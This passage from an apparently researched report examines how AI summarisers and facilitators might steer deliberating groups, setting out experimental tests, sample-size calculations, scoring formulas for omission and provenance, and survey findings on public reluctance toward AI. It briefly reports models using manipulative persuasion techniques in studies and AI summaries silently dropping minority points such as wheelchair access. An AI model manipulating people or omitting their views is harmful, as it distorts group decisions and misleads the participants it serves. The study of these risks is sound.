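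The most important gap for a deliberating group is that the eight techniques don't include omission. A calm, polite summary that left out wheelchair access would contain none of them, so it would score zero for manipulation.

#### When software does the scoring

Researchers increasingly use language models as judges because there are too many messages to read by hand. Akbulut and colleagues used one to find manipulative techniques. It matched expert labels on 94.8% of clear examples, but ordinary raters' labels on only 57.3% of a set of harder cases.

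The human labels weren't much more reliable. On a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between experts and ordinary raters was −0.05 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is what chance would produce, and agreement between experts and the model was 0.15. This suggests that people have no settled standard for borderline manipulation, so a better judge wouldn't fully solve the problem.

Judging which side a remark supports is easier, but people still disagree. For *Beyond Polarization*, four graduate students labelled 40 statements from a discussion as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neither. All four agreed on only 15 of them. The researchers compared each student's label, and GPT-4o's, with the average of the other three students' labels. GPT-4o was closer to the average in 36 of 160 comparisons, the student was closer in 10, and the rest were ties. GPT-4o could therefore reasonably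 stand in for a typical student on this task.

A judge that agrees with people on average can still bias an experiment that compares groups with and without AI. Random errors average out over many messages, but errors that favour one condition don't. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points to any message in polished prose, regardless of content. If AI coaching makes half of the messages polished, the AI groups' average score rises by 0.05 points. Researchers can check for this by asking people to score a random sample from each condition without telling them which is which. They also need to repeat the check on new topics, since the accuracy of DeliberationJudge, the model that scores summaries, fell sharply on questions outside its training.

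Tests with simulated participants can give different results from tests with people. Dale and colleagues plan to use them to screen new models, and would run an experiment with people only if the simulation produced an unusual result. But when Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of replies when instructed to and 22.3% when not. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. Such a screening test needs checking against human data before anyone relies on a normal result.

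### Four experiments that could separate help from steering

Researchers can change one thing about the AI's input or output and see whether the group's decision changes, rather than look for a better score.

*Swapping the labels.* Suppose the residents are comparing a council plan with a rival plan by local shops. The AI summarises the transcript twice, once with the true labels and once with the labels exchanged. Software then restores the true labels, so readers see the correct names in both versions and only the AI's treatment of the plans can differ.

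Let *x* be the effect of the arguments on support for the council's plan and *y* the effect of any favouritism towards the council's name. The summary written with true labels changes support by *x* + *y*, and the one written with swapped labels changes it by *x* − *y*. If support rises by 6 points with true labels and 2 points with swapped labels, then *x* is 4 and *y* is 2, so favouritism accounts for a third of the shift with true labels. The test fails if the AI can infer from the content whose plan is whose. Like the symmetry test, it can't detect an AI that drops every point raised by just one person.

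To test whether an AI passes on a particular remark, such as one about wheelchair access, researchers can generate ten summaries of the full transcript and ten of a transcript without the remark. They need several of each because a model's output varies from one run to the next. If access appears in nine of the first ten summaries and none of the second ten, the AI is passing the remark on reliably. If it appears in only one of the first ten, the AI is mostly dropping it.

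The next step is to show the summaries to different groups and compare their votes. Suppose that reading the remark in its original words lowers support for closure by 8 points, while summaries based on the full transcript lower it by 2 points compared with summaries based on the transcript without it. The AI has then passed on a quarter of the remark's effect. A low figure isn't always a fault, because removing one remark would change little if three other residents had made the same point.

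*Comparing several summaries of one discussion.* Suppose 400 people who weren't at the meeting read about it, with 40 people assigned at random to each of ten AI summaries. If half of all readers support the closure, chance alone would make the results for the ten summaries vary with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points. If the actual figure is 12 points, the part due to the summaries is

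√(12² − 7.9²) ≈ 9 points

A council that publishes only one summary lets chance shift the vote by about 9 points. But if all ten summaries omit access, they may produce identical votes and share the same error. Using different models or adding a summary written by a person makes a shared omission less likely.

Organisers can test whether a summary's omissions affected a vote by showing residents what it left out and asking them to vote again. Some groups should vote again without the disclosure, because the survey-only controls in *Beyond Polarization* changed their answers anyway. If support falls from 83% to 80% in those groups and from 83% to 60% in the groups shown the omitted information about access, the disclosure accounts for 20 points. This would show that the omission mattered, but not whether it was intentional. The result may understate the effect, because people who have voted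 in public may not want to change their vote.

Researchers have run experiments related to each of these tests.

| Test | Related experiment | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the labels | Akbulut and colleagues had an AI argue for or against each policy | The AI had instructions to take a side, in private chats |
| Removing a contribution | Tessler and colleagues withheld members' criticisms from some revised group statements | They withheld all the criticisms at once and measured how members ranked the statements |
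| Several summaries | Zhu and colleagues had five models summarise the same sets of opinions | Readers rated the summaries but didn't deliberate or vote |
| Disclosure and a new vote | Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people who knew about the bias | Knowing about a bias is different from reading the point that a summary left out |

### How many groups a test needs

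Any of these tests can miss steering if it includes too few groups. When people deliberate together, their final opinions aren't independent, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of groups than the number of people.

The most efficient design is paired, with every group using both versions of the AI in random order. Researchers calculate the difference between each group's two results. Let δ be the true average difference, σ the standard deviation of the differences across groups, and *d* = δ/σ. With *G* groups, the average observed difference has a standard error of σ/√*G*.

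By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as clear if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that mark in 80% of experiments, the true effect has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors away. So

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√*G*

and therefore

*G* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

| Effect (*d*) | Groups needed | People, in groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 96 |
| 0.3 | 88 | 264 |
| 0.2 | 197 | 591 |
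| 0.1 | 785 | 2,355 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires an experiment four times as large. Even an effect of *d* = 0.1 may matter. If the difference in support for closure typically varies by 20 percentage points from group to group, *d* = 0.1 is an average shift of 2 points. In groups of twelve, that is about one extra vote for every four groups. This could decide some close votes, and the same system might serve hundreds of groups.

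An experiment with 100 groups would miss an effect this small about five times in six. When it did detect the effect, it would overestimate its size, because only an estimate of about 0.2 or more would pass the 5% significance level. Small studies can therefore produce false reassurance and occasionally alarming results, even if the AI behaves the same way in all of them.

These figures are also optimistic, because a group can't discuss the same street twice as if for the first time. A paired experiment therefore needs two comparable questions, and differences between them add noise. If researchers use separate groups for each version, they need about 1,570 groups per version, assuming that results vary as much between groups as the paired differences do. By the same reasoning, the AI Reflector experiment, with about 130 groups per condition, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.35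 or more. For the shifts in charity allocations, with about 75 groups per condition, the minimum is about 0.46.

Testing many outcomes further increases the number of groups needed. If researchers test for 18 possible shifts and use the simplest correction for multiple tests, a paired experiment needs about 1,470 groups to detect an effect of 0.1 on any one shift.

Few councils could recruit that many people, but the first stage of the label and removal tests needs no participants. A researcher can generate a thousand summaries of one transcript and count how often wheelchair access appears. That would reveal a small but consistent tendency to drop the point, although measuring how many votes the omission changes would still require participants.

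## Design criteria and the conflicts between them

Few councils can run experiments with hundreds of groups, so most organisers will have to use design rules they can check at a single meeting. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes five rules for governments that use AI to digest public comments. The AI's account should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, be traceable to the evidence, be open to challenge and connect clearly to a decision. The last rule is mainly the council's responsibility, because correcting a summary does residents little good if no councillor reads it.

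The table lists eight criteria for the AI itself. The tests are quick checks that an organiser could run with a few people or an invented transcript, but an AI could pass them all and still steer a group.

| Criterion | Failure it answers | A quick test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The summary counts eight supporters instead of seven | Show each person the sentence that covers their view and ask if it is right | A few minutes each, and someone to fix the errors |
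| Retention of minority views | A point that one person raised disappears | Put a rare point in an invented transcript and count how many of ten summaries include it | A longer text, or less space for common views |
| Provenance | The summary contains a claim that nobody made | Pick five sentences at random and trace each to a remark | Processing time and some loss of privacy |
| Contestability | People notice a mistake but can't get it fixed | Plant an error in a rehearsal and time the correction | Staff time, and an advantage for persistent people |
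| Equal treatment of sides | The AI asks supporters harder questions than opponents | Swap the sides in a transcript and compare the outputs | Extra runs, and a risk of false balance when the evidence is unequal |
| Disclosure of the AI's role and instructions | People can't allow for an influence they don't know about | Ask a few invitees to explain what the AI will do | Some people may decline to come |
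| Training objectives that don't reward agreement as such | A vague or persuasive draft wins | Ask separately whether a draft is accurate and whether people agree with it | Less agreement, and a dispute over what to reward instead |
| Final approval by participants | The council publishes a text as the group's view without asking the group | Put "none of these" on the ballot and settle beforehand what happens if it wins | Time, and perhaps no joint text at all |

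### Scoring a draft for what it leaves out

Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, turns several of these criteria into formulas. Software first converts every contribution, and every clause of a draft, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups similar contributions into clusters, such as supporters, opponents and people worried about access. The similarity between a clause and a contribution, written sim, is close to 1 when they mean much the same thing. Three scores follow from it:

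- *Coverage* measures how well the draft represents all the clusters. For each cluster *C*ₖ, the software finds the clause *c* that best matches any contribution in the cluster, and it combines the results using weights *w*ₖ: Σ *w*ₖ max sim(*c*, *C*ₖ).
- *Diversity* is a similar average for minority clusters alone, which are those smaller than the median or those that people flag as under-represented. Each counts in proportion to its *salience*, which is higher for views that are rare, distinctive or important to participants.
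- *Erasure* adds up the important criticisms *x* that the draft neglects: Σ sal(*x*) × (1 − max sim(*c*, *x*)), where sal is salience.

The software chooses the draft with the highest value of

α × predicted endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

If β, γ and δ are zero, only endorsement determines the selection, which can favour vague or persuasive drafts. Suppose the residents have two drafts, only one of which deals with wheelchair access. The similarity and endorsement figures below are invented.

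| | Draft without access | Draft with access |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted endorsement | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best match with the seven supporters | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best match with the four opponents | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Best match with the twelfth resident | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Coverage, if every person counts equally | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Coverage, if every cluster counts equally | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Diversity | 0.30 | 0.80 |
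| Erasure, if the access point has a salience of 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The draft without access wins on endorsement alone. If all four weights are 0.25 and every person counts equally, the draft with access wins by 0.51 to 0.32. The draft without access wins if endorsement has more than about three-quarters of the total weight and the other three share the rest. The organiser still has to choose between counting people and counting positions, and must write that choice down to use the formula.

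Zaghouani suggests using PARM, a method in which one reward model takes the weights on the criteria as an input, so a facilitator can change them without retraining the model. The facilitator might give diversity more weight in early rounds and endorsement more weight at the end. But a facilitator could also use the weights to steer the outcome. In the example, raising the weight on endorsement from 0.5 to 0.8 for the last round would drop wheelchair access from the statement. Zaghouani therefore proposes that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on a range for each weight before the deliberation starts and sign the ranges as a "deliberation constitution".

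The scores also depend on a crude measure of similarity. The opposing claims "closure would shut out wheelchair users" and "closure would help wheelchair users" share most of their words, so software may rate them as similar. A draft that mentions wheelchairs without promising anything could also score higher. Zaghouani recommends flagging any cluster whose best match is below 0.7, but says people's judgements should set the threshold. Zaghouani also warns that organisers could manipulate diversity scores to appear inclusive.

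The Habermas Machine's reward model learned from people's rankings of statements. Another option is to ask people, "Does this text report your view correctly?" and train the model on their answers. People may still call a text accurate because they like its conclusion. Developers could check for this by changing a statement's conclusion, but not the sentence about the rater, and seeing whether the accuracy rating changes.

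### Tracing a sentence to its source

Provenance is a record that links each claim in an AI output to the contributions it rests on. Zaghouani's procedure for building one has five steps:

1. Software splits the text into clauses of roughly 10 to 25 words or word fragments.
2. A language model compares each clause with each contribution and scores how well they match.
3. A *knockout test* removes a contribution, generates the clause again and measures how much it changes.
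4. The software records any direct references, such as "I agree with what she said about taxis".
5. It combines the evidence into a confidence score, which people's own judgements of sources should calibrate.

A resident could then ask why a clause is there, or what happened to her own remark. The answer would include a margin of error, as in "Contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced this clause, with a confidence of 0.78 ± 0.09."

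Matching checks whether a resident said something similar to a sentence in the summary, while knockouts check whether the sentence depends on what residents said. If the summary says that closure would protect children, matching will find a resident who said something similar, but a language model might write that about any street closure. If the sentence still appears after the organiser deletes every remark about children, it came from the model and not from the residents. Deleting one remark at a time would miss this, because the remaining remarks would still support the sentence, so it makes sense to knock out whole clusters as well as single contributions.

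Provenance does not reveal omissions, because a missing point has no clause to trace. Zaghouani proposes an automatic check that every clause has at least one source with a confidence above 0.5. The one-page summary that left out wheelchair access could pass this check. The twelfth resident would learn of the omission only if she asked what her remark had influenced and was told that it had influenced nothing. A better default would be to tell all participants what their remarks influenced, whether or not they ask.

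Knockouts take little computation for a small group. Testing each of the twelve residents' contributions with ten fresh summaries, plus ten of the full transcript, takes 130 runs. Zaghouani estimates that knockouts add 50 to 60% to the cost of matching alone, and that they would take 15 minutes for 500 participants and 18 hours for 50,000. The estimated bill for the AI services is only $8 for 500 people and $800 for 50,000, but a facilitator would need half an hour to review the results for the smaller group and more than a day for the larger.

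The loss of privacy may matter more than the money. A record that links every clause to a speaker could discourage people from saying anything sensitive. Removing names gives little protection in a group of twelve, where people can recognise a speaker from a detail such as having a neighbour who uses a wheelchair. Zaghouani suggests letting participants choose who can see the links, and deleting data afterwards.

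Zaghouani has not tested any of these scores, traces or procedures on people. Zaghouani proposes an experiment with 750 participants in five conditions, including versions without provenance and without challenges, at a cost of $11,000 to $15,000, and calculates that detecting a medium-sized effect on endorsement would take 64 people per condition. If people deliberate in groups and the members of each group end up with similar views, it would take nearly 64 groups per condition, but the planned 150 people per condition would make only 30 groups of five.

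The evidence on other criteria is also incomplete. Zhu and colleagues asked people whether summaries represented views like theirs, and Tessler and colleagues showed that members preferred statements that used their criticisms. Neither experiment tested whether a participant who spots a mistake can get it corrected.

### Correcting the analysis before anyone leaves

Dembrane, a Dutch company, sells software that lets participants correct the AI's analysis during the meeting. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes how it works. People scan a code, put their phones on the table to record and talk in small groups. The software transcribes the conversations, picks out themes and produces an analysis, which the participants then check, challenge and refine. The company claims almost 3,000 projects in two years.

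The main attraction is timing, because the twelfth resident still remembers what she said about the taxi, her neighbours remember hearing it, and no councillor has read the wrong version yet. The equipment is also simple. An organiser of deliberative panels in Northern Ireland, who had been wary of technology, says in People Powered's *Voice Matters* that the group didn't have to buy laptops or phones. Bridge (2026), a Ukrainian project that tried the software in May, found that it saved people from taking notes and gave better results the more often they returned to it during the discussion. It still handled Ukrainian grammar poorly, and questions about trust and data security remained open.

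None of these accounts compares groups that could correct the analysis with groups that could not. Letting the whole group correct it could even harm a minority. If the residents edit the page together, seven supporters of closure may cut the point about access to half a sentence. And as Consultation Guru points out, making the analysis more accurate does not make the group more representative.

A facilitator can also check the text before participants see it. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes a 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette that deliberated in seven languages. At the end of the day, each member received a Dembrane summary in their own language, which a facilitator had reviewed. One of the paper's four co-authors runs Dembrane, so the paper's favourable examples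 of the software are not independent evidence.

#### Challenges and persistent people

Zaghouani's procedure for challenges is more formal. A participant flags a clause that misrepresents her contribution and explains why in at most 100 words. The system offers two or three other wordings, and a human facilitator settles any dispute, aiming to do so within four hours.

In Zaghouani's example, 200 people discuss transport, and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft statement mentions only "inclusive design", and its best match with their cluster is weak, at 0.52. One of the 12 objects that the draft ignores wheelchair-accessible vehicles and picks one of three new wordings. The system then updates the statement without a facilitator. This is quick, but one person has chosen words on behalf of the other 11, and the other 188 see the change only when they review the text.

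A right to challenge favours people with time, confidence and a good command of the language. The proposal therefore limits each person to about three challenges a round, with more for members of small clusters. If *p* is a cluster's share of the participants, each member gets

3 + 2 × (1 − *p*)

Each member of the 12-person cluster would get 4.9 challenges, and each member of a 120-person cluster would get 3.8. The larger cluster could still file about 456 challenges, compared with 59 for the smaller one. Even at three each, 200 people could file 600 challenges, which would take 50 hours to review at five minutes apiece.

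Participants can also force the organisers to reconsider a text, but only if about 20% of them support the request. That takes 40 people out of 200, so the 12 who care about disabled access could not do it alone. In the street meeting it would take three residents, so the twelfth resident could not do it alone either. A lower threshold would help her, but it would also help any two residents who want to stall the process.

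A better rule would let each resident correct the report of her own remark without the others' agreement, but require support from others to change the group's conclusion. The twelfth resident could then insist that the page mention her neighbour's taxi, but an opponent could not rewrite the recommendation by complaining repeatedly. A length limit on corrections would stop residents from using them to make long arguments.

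### Short texts, lone objections and false balance

In a group of twelve, organisers can mostly avoid the conflict between brevity and minority views by adding to the summary a list of points that only one person raised. In a large consultation, the list itself becomes long. If 500 people each make a unique twelve-word point, the list runs to 6,000 words, or half an hour of reading.

An organiser could show every reader the same short summary, plus ten of the 500 points chosen at random for each reader. With 1,000 readers, each point would reach about 20 people, who could flag it if it deserves wider attention. But readers would no longer all see the same text, so they couldn't check it together as easily. People could also organise to flag their own points.

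Keeping dissent can also mislead readers about how divided a group is. Zaghouani would require every draft to include at least one minority criticism and a line that names any unresolved conflict of values. If eleven residents want a new crossing and the twelfth dislikes the colour of the posts, a draft that must include a criticism may make this trivial complaint look like a serious division. People who read balanced narratives tend to lose track of how many hold each view.

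An organiser can report the numbers without adding pressure to conform by holding them back until after the vote. Residents read the reasons without the numbers and vote in private. The council then receives both the reasons and the count, so it still learns that eleven people agreed.

Some objections deserve space however few people hold them. A useful test is whether the objection would change the plan if it were true. The wheelchair objection passes, unlike an objection to the colour of the posts. A false claim, such as that the law forbids the closure, can also pass. The summary should then print the claim next to the evidence against it, even if that gives the two sides unequal space. Someone has to judge that evidence, preferably not a council that wants the closure.

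### The AI penalty

Telling people that AI will be involved in a deliberation may discourage some from taking part. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people in Germany in February 2025. Each read descriptions of six deliberation tasks, drawn at random from twelve, such as summarising, fact-checking and translation. The researchers randomly attributed three of the six to AI and three to people. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part and rated the quality of the process.

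Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34), and rated quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this the "AI penalty", and it was small on average, about 0.15 standard deviations for interest and 0.22 for quality. But it was clearest for many of the tasks that organisers most want to give to AI, including summarising contributions, structuring arguments and aggregating opinions. People minded AI fact-checking much less.

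The penalty also varied widely between people. The penalty on interest grew by 0.13 for each extra point on the scale of perceived AI risk, so it would be about 0.47 for someone one standard deviation more worried than average and 0.13 for someone one standard deviation less worried. The penalty was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, or who thought it could have a personality or a sense of humour. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found little or no penalty among those most favourable to AI.

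This is a problem for any group meant to resemble the public. If sceptics stay at home, those who remain will be more inclined to trust the AI's summary and perhaps less likely to challenge it. The panel could match the population on age, gender and education but not on attitudes to AI. An organiser who draws participants by lot could ask about these attitudes when recruiting and balance the group on them too.

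The survey doesn't show how many people would stay away. The deliberations were hypothetical, and no description combined AI with human review. Every respondent saw both AI and human versions, which may have made the contrast more noticeable than it would be in a real invitation. Attitudes may have changed since early 2025 and may differ outside Germany.

Not mentioning the AI might fill more seats, but it would withhold information that many people care about. If they found out later, they might distrust the whole process. Chwalisz and colleagues see this danger wherever distrust of AI is already high. An invitation can state the AI's role in two sentences and link to the full instructions. Offering a table with a human note-taker would give sceptics a way to take part, but some residents would then work from a different kind of summary.

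Disclosure doesn't make the influence harmless, either. Enríquez and colleagues point out that a manipulative system could be fully open about how it works. Chwalisz and colleagues quote a similar point from Shutaro Aoyama, who helped build a reflection tool used in Japanese assemblies: "Transparency addresses intentional bias; it doesn't solve emergent framing effects." The order of the tool's questions and the language of its summaries still shape what people think, even if nobody intends it.

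### Three views of how much the AI should do

In DemocracyNext's paper, Chwalisz and colleagues judge a tool by its effect on people's ability to deliberate. They list seven "deliberative muscles", including reasoning, dialogue and the ability to tolerate conflict. They borrow a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer, who calls a tool *complementary* if people keep the skill without the tool, as they do with arithmetic after training on an abacus, and *competitive* if the skill fades.

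Enríquez and colleagues put more weight on reaching people who would otherwise never deliberate. They accept AI help under four principles: it should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, promote equality and add to active citizenship without replacing it. Their safeguards include having humans check what the AI writes, offering several options instead of one recommendation, and making the AI's help optional.

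In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong describe the Stanford platform that Taiwan used, which had hosted more than 30,000 people by the end of 2025. They are cautious about AI that could change a conversation irreversibly, and they require a human in the loop for most live interventions.

The three positions differ most clearly on particular jobs.

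| Job | Chwalisz and colleagues | Enríquez and colleagues | Gelauff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with harsh language | Softening it may leave people less able to handle conflict | Flag it and suggest other wording | Software flags it, the room may vote, and a supervisor decides |
| Finding common ground | The group should do this itself, perhaps starting from an AI draft | AI may find agreement in what people wrote, but generating it risks replacing them | Groups need not agree; they write and rank questions for experts |
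| Deciding who speaks | A job for a human facilitator, whom AI may prompt in private | Automatic turn-taking can give people more equal chances | An automatic queue, with private prompts for quiet people |

On harsh language, Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which AI-suggested rephrasing improved political conversations without changing people's views on the policy. This doesn't resolve the worry that people will lose skills they need in later conversations without the AI. An organiser could test for that by giving half the groups the tool in one session, then comparing how all the groups cope without it in the next. Chwalisz and colleagues admit that few tools have been tested this way, so they mostly infer a tool's effects from what it does. They also accept that a tool can weaken one skill and make room for another, as a calculator does.

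People disagree more sharply about whether AI should sort comments into themes. Enríquez and colleagues treat sorting as a natural job for AI. A facilitator quoted in the DemocracyNext paper calls it "the heart of the process", and others describe groups losing energy when AI takes over. Another practitioner describes a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. Much of this disagreement is about scale. Twelve residents can sort their comments on a table in half an hour and will probably understand one another better for it, but no group can sort 10,000 comments that way.

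"Human in the loop" also involves less human oversight than the phrase may suggest. The Stanford software sends a prompt to everyone after 20 seconds of silence, and to anyone who hasn't spoken for about three minutes. Some prompts name the argument the group has discussed least, which influences the discussion as it happens, and no supervisor approves each one. As a safeguard, experts vetted the arguments beforehand. This keeps out invented claims, but the software can't draw attention to an issue such as wheelchair access unless the organisers had already thought of it.

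The platform skips some prompts at random so that its builders can measure how well the prompts work. The same data could show whether prompting people with an argument against a proposal lowers support for it.

Software can also ask before it acts. Chancellor (2025) describes design sessions for an AI co-host in video meetings, where people wanted it to ask questions before intervening. The researchers then tried a prototype in an exploratory lab study with 68 people in 12 groups. They didn't study civic deliberation, but the idea would suit the twelfth resident, who may prefer a private "Would you like to come in here?" to hearing her name called.

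### Who controls the question, the prompt and the model

The human in the loop usually works for the organiser. On the Stanford platform, administrators normally set the order of the arguments and decide which appear on the main screen and which only after a click. They can enter a room unseen, message or silence a participant, and force the result of a poll on whether to move to the next topic. They need some of these powers to deal with abuse or a stuck discussion, but the same powers would let them end the discussion of the street just before someone mentions access.

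Enríquez and colleagues cite research in which people felt better represented, and thought the procedure fairer, when comments began with views like their own and moved to different ones. An operator could use this ordering to make people comfortable with disagreement or with a biased process.

Residents can check some of the operator's choices for themselves, but not all of them.

| The operator chooses | Residents can check | An outsider would have to check |
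|---|---|---|
| The question | Whether it allows the answer they want to give | Whether another wording would have changed the vote |
| The briefing and listed arguments | Whether their own argument is there | Which arguments the organisers rejected, and why |
| The prompt, or the AI's instructions | Whether the published version seems fair | Whether the software used that version |
| The model | Its name, if the organiser gives it | Whether it favours one side over many runs |
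| The rule for choosing a draft | Whether they accept the final text | What the rejected drafts contained |

Residents can mostly check only how a summary represents their own contributions. Twelve people together can therefore verify a summary of their own meeting quite well, but not a summary of 40 other meetings, and they can't tell if the model presents cyclists' arguments more favourably than drivers'. To make those checks possible, the organiser has to save the prompt, the model's exact version, the transcript and every draft, and let someone independent rerun the process. Zaghouani recommends independent auditors with access to the logs. Enríquez and colleagues favour open-source platforms, which let communities inspect and adapt the software, although open code doesn't show which prompt a council used.

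A final vote doesn't make up for missing checks. Zaghouani suggests having a random subset of participants review the text, then having everyone vote on a revised version, with a minimum turnout. This would catch errors that participants can recognise. But if the question left out weekend closure, or the software discarded every draft that mentioned access, the residents could approve the text without knowing what it omitted.

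A rule that participants can easily understand may be worth a small loss in performance. When Gelauff and colleagues tested early versions of their platform, they compared a simple speaking queue with a weighted one that shared time slightly more equally but was harder to follow. The tests favoured the simple queue, in which anyone can see who is next.
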